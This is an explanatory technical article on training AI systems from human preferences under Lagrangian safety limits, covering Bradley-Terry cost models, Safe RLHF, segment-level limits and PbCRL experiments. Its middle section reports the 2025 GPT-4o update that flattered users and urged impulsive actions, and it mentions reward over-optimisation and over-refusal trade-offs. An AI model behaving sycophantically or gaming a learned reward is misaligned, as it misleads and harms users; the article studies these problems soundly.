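# Safety-constrained policy learning from human preferences with Lagrangian methods

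## Learning from comparisons while keeping harm below a limit

Safety-constrained policy learning from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour while keeping a measure of harm within a limit. The system may be a language model, a robot or a self-driving car. Training produces a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation or, for a language model, of each response to a prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, a programmer writes a reward function that gives every action a number, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can still watch two attempts and say which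 is better, and whether either was dangerous. The methods use both kinds of judgement, and a weight called a Lagrange multiplier sets how much the limit on harm counts during training.

### When people prefer the unsafe option

Some drivers would rather roll slowly through a stop sign than stop completely. This is illegal, but a car that learned only from its owner's comparisons could learn to do it. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) open *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* with this example. In their small pilot study, eight people compared simulated drives past a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Every drive they saw obeyed the traffic rules, yet standard preference-learning methods fitted to their comparisons usually led to unsafe selections. This suggests that a learned preference for brisk driving can carry over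 to drives that nobody approved.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives two chatbot answers to the question "How to become a serial killer". One refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other complies, and is more complete and better organised. The second answer is more helpful but also harmful. Milder versions of this conflict occur in everyday use. In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated flattering, agreeable answers as higher in quality, although those answers left them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

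Suppose labellers must give one overall verdict on the serial-killer answers, and half pick the helpful answer while half pick the refusal. A single score that fits these verdicts rates the two answers as equal, just as it would rate two interchangeable answers about the weather, so it doesn't show that the labellers disagreed about how much harm should count. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on one overall preference, its helpfulness improved notably, but its harmlessness improved far less than with separate judgements. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) reports a difference in the same direction in a small driving test.

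### From comparisons to scores

In control tasks, labellers usually judge a trajectory segment rather than a whole trajectory, such as a full car journey. A segment is a short recorded stretch of states and the actions taken in them, σ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₖ, aₖ). Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. For a language model, labellers normally judge a complete response.

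The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and an option that scores 2 higher than the other is preferred with a probability of about 0.88. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. A trajectory segment's score is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the scoring function to maximize the preference likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the preferences people actually gave.

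The predicted outcome of a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' harm scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore rank responses from less to more harmful without showing where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. A limit on harm requires that boundary, which the methods get from additional safety labels or some other fixed reference.

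An alternative way to score a segment is to add up its advantages instead of its rewards. Here, the advantage of an action measures how far it falls short of the best action available in that state. A clip of a car making a sensible turn may earn no reward if it ends before the car reaches its destination, but its advantages can still be as high as possible.

A learned score is trustworthy only for behaviour similar to what people judged. If training pushes hard enough, a language model may find responses that score well and read badly. Most methods therefore start from a reference policy and charge the new policy for straying from it. The charge is the KL penalty:

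$$\beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and β is the weight of the penalty. A response that the new policy gives twice as often as the reference policy contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the average. When β is 0.1, this subtracts about 0.07 points of reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the penalty preserves language quality and guards against over-optimising the learned reward.

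### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The standard setting for a limit on harm is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit on the total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show the structure:

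$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less, and b is the safety limit. For a language model that answers a single prompt, each sum has only one term, and the objective usually also includes the KL penalty. Linear programming can solve small problems whose transition probabilities are all known (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025), but driving and conversation are far larger problems.

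The limit applies to the expected cost, which is a weaker requirement than keeping every response below the limit. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which forbid a violation at any step, from soft constraints, which hold on average over a trajectory. Dai and colleagues first wrote down the hard version, then replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every response. If harmless answers have a cost of −2, harmful ones have a cost of 6 and the limit is 0, a model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten has an average cost of −1.2, well below the limit.

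The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective by means of a multiplier λ, which may not be negative:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - b\bigr)$$

One optimisation changes the policy to raise L, and the other changes λ to lower it. If a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the expected cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and L is lowest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. The policy with the highest L, when λ is set to minimise L for each policy, is therefore the best policy within the limit. A policy and multiplier form a saddle point when changing the policy alone cannot raise L and changing λ alone cannot lower it. Many papers minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, which flips the signs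 and gives the problem its usual name, min-max.

One can also fix λ first, find the policy that maximizes L, and record that maximum. The maximum as a function of λ is the dual function, and the λ that minimizes it is the multiplier. With λ fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r − λc, so existing algorithms apply. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as the common approach, with λ updated in parallel. The two orders of optimization do not always give the same result. For the language-model problem with a KL penalty, Chittepu and colleagues ensure that they do by assuming that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Such results consider all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, so the match may be approximate in practice.

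### A multiplier that moves and a weight that stays put

The usual update for λ takes one line:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - b)\bigr)$$

The hat marks a measured estimate of the expected cost, and η is a step size. With a limit of 10 and a step size of 0.1, a measured cost of 14 raises λ by 0.4, and a cost of 7 lowers it by 0.3 unless it reaches zero first. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and ventilation control, uses this rule with a ceiling on λ. It compares the rule with a fixed penalty weight, which is a multiplier chosen in advance and never updated. The adjusted reward equals the fixed-penalty reward exactly when λ = 1.

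Choosing the weight beforehand is hard. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tried fixed weights on a simulated robot task, Ant-Circle. With a weight of 1, the policies collected reward but incurred massive costs, while with a weight of 5 they kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 on a language model and also found that the extremes improved one objective at the expense of the other.

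A weight that once worked can also stop working when other parts of the reward change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a reward signal would not by itself have loosened an explicit limit on sycophancy. But enforcing such a limit would have required measuring sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it.

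A fixed weight would express the same trade-off if the designer could guess the final value of λ. With an adjustable weight, the designer instead states how much harm is acceptable, and training searches for the weight that keeps harm within that limit. However, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, reports that some violations persist even when the weights adapt, and suggests that one reason may be that the weight adjusts after the policy has already broken the limit.

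### Fixed datasets and long tasks

Christiano and colleagues collected feedback online, while the policy was training. Their program picked pairs of new clips of the policy's behaviour, asked a person to compare them and refitted the reward model to the answers. This kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward, because people soon saw the odd behaviour and ranked it lower.

Offline learning uses a fixed dataset and collects no new data. It suits tasks in which experiments are expensive or dangerous, and the dataset may include unsafe attempts such as high-speed collisions. According to Xu and colleagues, a policy that maximises estimated value drifts towards actions whose value is overestimated, often ones that the data hardly cover. An online policy would try such an action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline policy can't try it, so the error remains.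 Underestimating cost causes a further problem in a Lagrangian method, because λ falls when it should rise.

Some of the recorded behaviour is unsafe, so Xu and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, keeping the policy close to the data, may break the cost limit. Deleting the unsafe records removes that conflict but also discards high-reward actions that a safe policy could have used.

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, is between the two. The language model generates new responses throughout training, but learned models score them, and people provide new judgements only between rounds.

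Most of these methods treat a language model's complete response as one action, although the model writes it token by token. Each response receives a score, and the next prompt does not depend on it. This setting, called a contextual bandit, fits a single question better than a long conversation. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn exchanges as a limitation of their work.

In driving, each action changes the situation for the next one. If a policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of slipping into a state it handles badly, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is about 63 per cent. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in learned rewards and costs build up in the same way over long control tasks, so a method that works for chatbots may not work for these tasks.

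Labelling also becomes harder, because the consequences continue after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A labeller who believes the trained car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but if the car turns out to be less skilled, that preference will have taught it to drive where a small error is fatal. The paper's human study confirmed that people's beliefs about a system's ability change which clips they prefer.

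### Where the methods came from

Constrained Markov decision processes go back at least to Eitan Altman's 1999 treatment, and by 2017 researchers were training neural networks under such constraints. That same year, Christiano and colleagues applied preference learning to Atari games and simulated robots. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022) was an early combination of the two ideas. It gave a simulated car the easy goal of driving at a target speed and learned people's preferences about lanes and distances as constraints. Dai and colleagues combined the ideas for language models in 2023, using a formulation that *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the standard constrained objective. Direct methods, which fit the policy to stored preference data without a reinforcement-learning stage, followed with *Enhancing LLM Safety via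 Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), then SafeDPO in 2025, and PreSa, Gong and colleagues' method for control tasks. SafeDPO and PreSa also do without separate reward and cost models. Current work takes three approaches: training with separate reward and cost models, solving for the multiplier when the best policy has a known closed form, and learning directly from stored comparisons and safety labels.

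## Collecting the feedback and setting the safety limit

### One judgement or two

A labeller who compares two chatbot answers can give one overall preference or judge usefulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues tried both methods on the responses from the first round of their project. Labellers who judged the two qualities separately agreed with one another on 69.00 per cent of usefulness comparisons and 66.53 per cent of safety comparisons. With a single overall preference, agreement was 61.65 per cent. The researchers also checked a tenth of the work themselves, and approved at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements but less than 80 per cent of the overall preferences.

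A likely reason is that labellers giving a single verdict must each decide how much weight to give harm, as with the serial-killer answers. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so agreement was 17 to 19 points above chance for the separate judgements and about 12 points above for the combined ones.

The separate judgements followed a two-stage scheme that many of the same researchers had developed for *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of questions and answers. In the first stage, a labeller checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A pair with a dangerous question can therefore be safe if the answer removes the risk. In the second stage, the labeller ranks several answers to the same question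 twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed recipe for methamphetamine ranks high for helpfulness and last for harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that labellers might struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they wrote two guides with examples. They kept 70 of about 200 applicants, all of whom had matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' own answers in a test. Even so, separate questions do not ensure high agreement. In the larger version of BeaverTails, labellers agreed on 62.39 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91 per cent of harmlessness comparisons, no better than for the combined verdicts in the later project. The choice of responses and the training of labellers may matter as much as the number of questions.

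The same answer can also be labelled safe or unsafe depending on the list of harms used. BeaverTails counts controversial political topics and non-violent unethical behaviour as possible harms, and *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for adapting safety checks to new rules, notes that other lists of hazards differ. A model trained on such labels learns what the list counts as harmful as well as the individual judgements.

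### Comparisons, safety labels or both

A safety label marks a response as safe or unsafe but not how harmful it is, so a mild insult and instructions for a bomb get the same label. A comparison only ranks two responses against each other.

Safety labels are easier to agree on than comparisons. Ji and colleagues report 81.68 per cent agreement on the labels, about 20 points more than on either kind of comparison. Chance agreement is close to 50 per cent for both labels and comparisons, as 55 per cent of the labels were "unsafe". Two responses can be almost equally harmful, which makes them hard to rank even when both are clearly unsafe. Labelling can also require fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, and six responses need six labels but form 15 pairs, although a labeller can cover all the pairs with one ranking.

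The safety labels and the comparisons overlap. Ji and colleagues required every harmless response to rank above every harmful one, so when a pair contains one of each, the labels already determine the comparison. Comparisons add information only when both responses have the same label, such as which of two harmful responses is worse.

This extra information appears to help language models. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the score of a plain safety classifier, training improved harmlessness much less. The evidence from control tasks is weaker, because it comes from two tasks with opposite results. Gong and colleagues adapted Safe RLHF to simulated robots and trained one version of its cost model on labels alone, without comparisons. On a scale where the limit is 1, this change raised the cost from 0.87 to 1.19 in a task with a drone but lowered it from 1.65 to 1.52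 in a task with a ball.

Several methods omit one kind of safety feedback. PreSa, Gong and colleagues' method, uses usefulness comparisons and safety labels but not safety comparisons, because these are often scarce and expensive. *BSO* (2026) uses the same kinds of feedback for language models and subtracts a fixed amount from the usefulness score of every unsafe response, so an insult loses as many points as instructions for building a bomb.

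Other work uses comparisons alone. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a score for each safety property from comparisons on that property. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies comparisons from two groups of people, where the policy must serve one group while keeping the other's welfare above a minimum. Both papers then have to define what a limit on a learned score means.

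### Why comparisons cannot fix an absolute limit

Suppose one cost model gives two responses to a prompt costs of 1 and −1, and another gives them 5 and 3. The difference is 2 in both cases, so no number of comparisons can favour one model over the other.

Under the first model, a policy meets a limit of 0 on average if it gives the less harmful response at least half the time. Under the second, every mixture of the two responses has an average cost between 3 and 5, so no policy can meet that limit, and the usual update would increase the multiplier without bound.

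The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt. If C(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x, then adding any function f(x) leaves every comparison unchanged, because people compare responses to the same prompt:

$$\bigl[C(x,y_1)+f(x)\bigr]-\bigl[C(x,y_2)+f(x)\bigr]=C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)$$

If we added 10 to the safety score of every answer about cooking and subtracted 10 from the score of every answer about explosives, the model would fit the comparisons equally well. The usefulness score can be shifted in the same way, but that does no damage, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers are best.

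Training still gives the cost model a particular zero point. The training often includes a small penalty on large scores, which favours scores that average about zero for each prompt. If the data contains only comparisons, zero then marks a typical response in the dataset. About half the answers to a harmless cookery question could therefore have positive costs, and about half the answers to a question about explosives could have negative ones.

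### Anchoring zero with safety labels

Dai and colleagues fix the zero by treating each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response y₀, which lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. They set its cost to 0 for every prompt. If a labeller marks y as unsafe, this amounts to judging y more harmful than y₀. The Bradley-Terry model gives that judgement the probability

$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y_0)=\sigma\bigl(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\bigr)=\sigma\bigl(C(x,y)\bigr)$$

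where σ is the logistic function. If the labeller marks y as safe, y₀ is the more harmful of the two, with probability σ(−C(x, y)). Writing s = +1 for an unsafe label and s = −1 for a safe one combines both cases into σ(s · C(x, y)). Nobody has to write the boundary response, since only its cost appears in the formula.

The cost model then maximises the likelihood of the comparison and of both labels. Taking negative logarithms turns the product of the three probabilities into a loss:

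$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(x,y_w)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(x,y_l)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here y_w is the response the labeller judged more harmful and y_l is the other one. In the example above, suppose the first response is unsafe and the second is safe. The comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss under both cost models. Costs of 1 and −1 fit the safety labels reasonably well, and the total loss is 0.75. Costs of 5 and 3 put the safe response well above zero, on the unsafe side, and the total loss is 3.18.

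The safety labels fix the zero point of the cost scale firmly only when a prompt has both safe and unsafe answers. If every recorded answer to a prompt is safe, the loss keeps falling as the answers' costs become more negative, and only the penalty on large scores or the network's training on similar prompts stops the costs from drifting. The labels are also uncertain near the boundary. On test data, Dai and colleagues' cost model put 95.62 per cent of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the second and third. It ranked pairs by harm correctly 74 to 76 per cent of the time in all three rounds.

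The team set the limit on average cost at 0 in the first round and lowered it to −3 for the next two as a safety margin. Under the model, a response with a cost of exactly −3 has a 95 per cent chance of being labelled safe, but an average cost of −3 across responses does not guarantee that chance.

### Setting the limit relative to the reference policy

The other remedy needs no safety labels. Instead of an absolute cost, the designer specifies how much less harmful the new policy has to be than the reference policy. Huang and colleagues state this in terms of safety scores, where higher is better. In terms of costs, with a required improvement of m, it becomes

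$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}C(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}C(x,y)\bigr]\le -m$$

Any shift f(x) appears in both averages, so it cancels. Suppose the reference policy gives the two responses in the example equally often. Its average cost is 0 under the first cost model and 4 under the second. If m is 0.5, the new policy's average must be at most −0.5 under the first model and 3.5 under the second. In both cases, it has to give the less harmful response at least 75 per cent of the time.

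Huang and colleagues call the relative and absolute forms mathematically equivalent, whereas Latham and Moharrami call them different constraints. Each description is right in a different situation. Once the cost function is fixed, subtracting the reference policy's average cost from an absolute limit gives the corresponding relative limit. Someone who has only comparisons can't make this conversion, because comparisons don't reveal that average on an absolute scale.

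A relative limit ensures that the policy improves on the reference policy, but it doesn't establish that the result is safe. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to 53.08 per cent of their evaluation prompts. A policy could be clearly better than that and still be unfit for use. If the reference policy is already very safe, the same required improvement may be impossible or may force the model to refuse harmless requests. A relative limit makes sense when the starting model's behaviour is well understood. If harm must stay below a given level, someone has to judge which scores correspond to that level.

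### From whole trajectories to segments

In control tasks the limit usually applies to a whole trajectory, while labellers judge short segments. Gong and colleagues scale the limit in proportion to length. If a trajectory of T steps may have a total cost of at most b, a segment of k steps may have at most

$$b_k=b\,\frac{k}{T}$$

With a limit of 20 collisions in 640 steps, a 64-step segment may contain at most two. The researchers applied this rule automatically, using the costs recorded in a benchmark dataset. They write that the scaled limit is stricter and guarantees that a policy that stays within the limit on each segment also stays within the limit on the whole trajectory.

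The arithmetic is correct for a complete trajectory. If the 640 steps are divided into ten segments that do not overlap, and each has at most two collisions, the trajectory has at most 20. This bound requires every segment to be safe. If nine segments have no collisions and the tenth has 30, then 90 per cent of the segments are safe, but the trajectory is well over its limit. A random sample of labelled segments may miss the tenth. The labels also describe recorded behaviour, whereas the guarantee would have to cover the segments that the trained policy produces.

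A trajectory can stay within its safety limit and still contain segments labelled unsafe. A trajectory with five collisions is far below the limit of 20, but if all five occur in one segment, that segment exceeds its limit of two and gets an unsafe label. Shorter segments make this more common. A 16-step segment has a limit of 0.5, so a single collision makes it unsafe, even though the full trajectory may contain 20. The rule therefore penalises costs that occur close together, and a policy trained on the labels may avoid a brief risky manoeuvre that the original limit would have allowed.

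Shorter segments give stricter labels, but they did not make policies safer on average when Gong and colleagues tried segments of 32, 64 and 128 steps. Across the seven tasks with results for all three lengths, the average cost was 1.05, 0.91 and 0.90 times the limit, respectively. In AntCircle, a task with a simulated ant, PreSa exceeded the limit almost fourfold at every length, which shows that labels consistent with a trajectory limit do not ensure that training will meet it.

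The limit also determines how many examples of each kind the dataset contains. Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 segments, for each task. The table gives the resulting labels for two of the tasks.

| Trajectory limit | BallRun: safe | BallRun: unsafe | DroneRun: safe | DroneRun: unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4,045 | 15,955 | 11,551 | 8,449 |
| 20 | 5,194 | 14,806 | 12,038 | 7,962 |
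| 40 | 8,010 | 11,990 | 13,054 | 6,946 |

At the strictest limit in BallRun, 80 per cent of segments are unsafe, so a classifier that called every segment unsafe would be right 80 per cent of the time without learning anything about safe driving. An unweighted loss gives the unsafe segments about four times as much influence as the safe ones. PreSa corrects for this by weighting safe and unsafe segments separately, and a later section reports the effect.

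Raising the limit from 10 to 40 almost doubled the number of segments labelled safe in BallRun. Gong and colleagues could recompute these labels because they had the true costs. When people label the segments, they judge safety against a particular limit, so changing it later may mean asking them again. Judgements about which of two segments is more harmful remain valid when the limit changes.

### When the ranking is right and the average is wrong

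Anchoring zero lets a cost model identify unsafe trajectories, but the constraint depends on the average cost, so the model must also estimate how unsafe they are. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) address this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They assume that the reward is known but the costs and the limit are not. People compare whole trajectories by safety and label each one as safe or unsafe, and a cost model learns the constraint from these comparisons and labels.

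Suppose nine of a policy's ten trajectories have a true cost of 10, the other has a true cost of 200, and the limit on the average is 25. The average is 29, so the policy breaks the limit. A learned model might give the nine safe trajectories a cost of −1 and the unsafe one a cost of 3. The model ranks the trajectories correctly and puts each on the correct side of zero, but its average is −0.6, so the policy appears to be within the limit.

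Li and colleagues argue that such cases are common because one accident makes another more likely, as when a robot hits one obstacle and soon afterwards hits another. A few trajectories therefore have very large total costs, which gives the cost distribution a heavy right tail. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution and so underestimates the average cost. A possible reason is that the logistic function levels off at high costs. At a cost of 3, the model already gives an unsafe label a probability of 0.95, so raising the cost to 30 improves the fit very little.

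Their method, PbCRL, changes the loss for unsafe trajectories. The usual term is −log σ(Ĉ(τ)), where Ĉ(τ) is the learned cost of trajectory τ. PbCRL subtracts a positive number δ, the width of a "dead zone" above the boundary:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\hat{C}(\tau)-\delta\bigr)$$

The learned cost of an unsafe trajectory now has to exceed δ, rather than 0, before the model gives the trajectory's label a probability above one half. With δ = 1 and a learned cost of 1, the gradient pushes the cost upwards with a strength of 0.50, compared with 0.27 under the usual loss. Li and colleagues prove that this gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost after the same number of training steps. The proof treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number that only this term changes, but in a real network all trajectories share parameters. It also shows only that the tail moves to the right. A safety label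 doesn't show whether the true cost was 30 or 300, so choosing the right size of δ requires other information.

PbCRL sets the safety limit partly from new labels. It first trains the cost model on stored data with a fixed δ. During policy training, people label a small number of new trajectories, and PbCRL adjusts δ to bring the share that the model predicts to be unsafe closer to the share that people mark unsafe.

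A second addition, the signal-to-noise loss, encourages the model to spread its costs out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SNR}}=-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat{C}(\tau)\bigr)}{H(p)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H(p) is the entropy (disorder) of the preference labels, and ζ is a weight. If all trajectories have nearly the same learned cost, the costs give little indication of how to change the policy. Li and colleagues show that a higher variance raises an upper bound on the size of the policy's gradient, though a higher bound does not guarantee a larger gradient.

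The PbCRL experiments cover six simulated robot tasks. Three involve running under a speed limit, and the other three involve reaching a target, pushing an object or pressing a button while avoiding obstacles. The table compares PbCRL with three alternatives: a standard Bradley-Terry cost model; RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each step; and training on the true costs. All four use a Lagrange multiplier or a closely related constraint. Each cell gives the true cost, with the reward in brackets.

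| Task | Limit | True costs known | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 (2619) | 5.58 (2494) | 3.26 (2084) | 4.66 (2367) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 (3057) | 4.91 (2807) | 3.66 (2415) | 4.62 (2659) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 (5876) | 5.89 (5948) | 4.05 (4816) | 4.85 (5247) |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 (23.50) | 26.97 (24.26) | 8.20 (5.78) | 18.50 (23.41) |
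| Push | 35 | 36.17 (4.77) | 41.85 (4.09) | 20.05 (1.07) | 34.86 (3.20) |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 (8.96) | 50.78 (9.01) | 4.26 (−2.01) | 37.51 (8.73) |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit in all six tasks. The standard model exceeded it in five, most clearly in the three with obstacles. In the running tasks the excess was smaller than the variation between training runs, and in Walker2d the standard model met the limit and earned more reward. RLSF was safe in all six tasks but lost most of the reward in the obstacle tasks.

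On the Button task, the standard model's learned cost averaged −0.51, just within its limit of 0, but the true cost was 50.78, above the limit of 40. The model's accuracy on test data was 82 per cent, slightly higher than PbCRL's 80 per cent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that its average learned cost was too low.

The dead zone seems to account for most of the improvement in safety. In the Goal task, the cost was 28.05 with δ = 0, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2, while the reward fell from 24.55 to 22.51. The signal-to-noise loss mainly affected reward and speed. Without it, the final cost was about the same, but the reward was 20.7 instead of 23.4. With ten times the chosen weight, the reward fell to 6.5. Lowering the limit for the standard model, much as Dai and colleagues did when they moved theirs to −3, also reduced the true cost, but Li and colleagues report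 that it gave a worse balance between cost and reward. They also point out that there is no obvious way to choose the new limit without knowing the true costs.

These results depend on favourable data. In the robot and driving tasks, a program answered all the queries using the true costs, with 18,000 queries before policy training and 2,000 during it. The stored trajectories came from an agent trained on the true costs, and such an agent would not be available if the costs were unknown. Learning from a fixed dataset also rules out the queries made during policy training. Without them, PbCRL exceeded the limit in both tasks where Li and colleagues tried this, with a cost of 22.70 in Goal and 37.48 in Push.

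Mistakes in the answers also reduce the benefit. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions in the Goal task. With 10 per cent of the preferences wrong, the distance was 36.8 for PbCRL and 60.1 for the standard model. With 30 per cent wrong, PbCRL was slightly worse, at 82.8 against 79.6. Human comparisons may have an error rate close to 30 per cent. Labellers in BeaverTails agreed on harmlessness 61 per cent of the time, which means that each is wrong about 27 per cent of the time if they make independent mistakes at the same rate.

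The shape of the distribution may not be the whole explanation either. In a simulated driving task with correct labels, the two models' distributions were almost equally close to the true one, at distances of 5.9 and 6.0, but only the standard model exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using the human judgements from Safe RLHF. Another language model rated PbCRL's answers better than the starting model's for harmlessness in 82.1 per cent of cases, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF. For helpfulness, the figures were 80.7 and 79.4 per cent.

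## Training with separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, trains a language model against a reward model and a cost model at the same time. The letters stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers who work on safety limits for language models still often build on it or use it as a baseline. One round of training goes as follows:

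1. The current model answers a set of prompts, and labellers compare the answers and give them safety labels.
2. The researchers fit the reward model to the usefulness comparisons, and the cost model to the safety comparisons and labels.
3. The policy writes answers to training prompts, and the two models score them.
4. The training program estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) added to the reward and to the cost.
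5. It changes the policy slightly to raise the reward and lower the cost, in proportions that depend on λ.
6. It updates λ from a moving average of the cost.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat many times within a round. Both scoring models start as copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model the same size as the policy, and each has a new final layer that outputs a single number.

### From scores to a new policy

The two models score complete answers, but the policy chooses one token at a time, so the program uses advantages to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. A token's advantage is how much higher the expected score is after choosing that token than the policy's average from that point. This is the usual meaning of the word, which differs slightly from the one introduced earlier for segments. A network called a critic predicts the final score from the text so far. If it predicts a reward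 of 2.0 before a token and 2.6 after it, the token's advantage is about 0.6. Dai and colleagues combine such differences over several later tokens and compute one advantage for reward, A^R, and another for cost, A^C.

Their learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, in small steps. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. For an advantage A, PPO maximises the average of

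$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint. Dai and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so if a token had a probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.22 brings no further gain. Clipping limits how far a single batch of answers can move the policy.

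The negative of this average is a loss. Safe RLHF computes one loss for reward and one for cost, then combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_R-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\bigr)$$

Ignoring clipping, each token's combined advantage is (A^R − λA^C)/(1 + λ). Suppose a token has a reward advantage A^R of 1 and a cost advantage A^C of 0.6. Its combined advantage is 0.2 when λ is 1, so training makes the token more likely, but −0.2 when λ is 3, so training makes it less likely.

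The printed formula has a flaw in how it clips the cost. Taking the minimum limits the update when training tries to raise a quantity, but here training tries to lower the cost, so the minimum doesn't limit how far one batch can reduce the probability of a high-cost token. Clipping the combined advantage would restore that limit.

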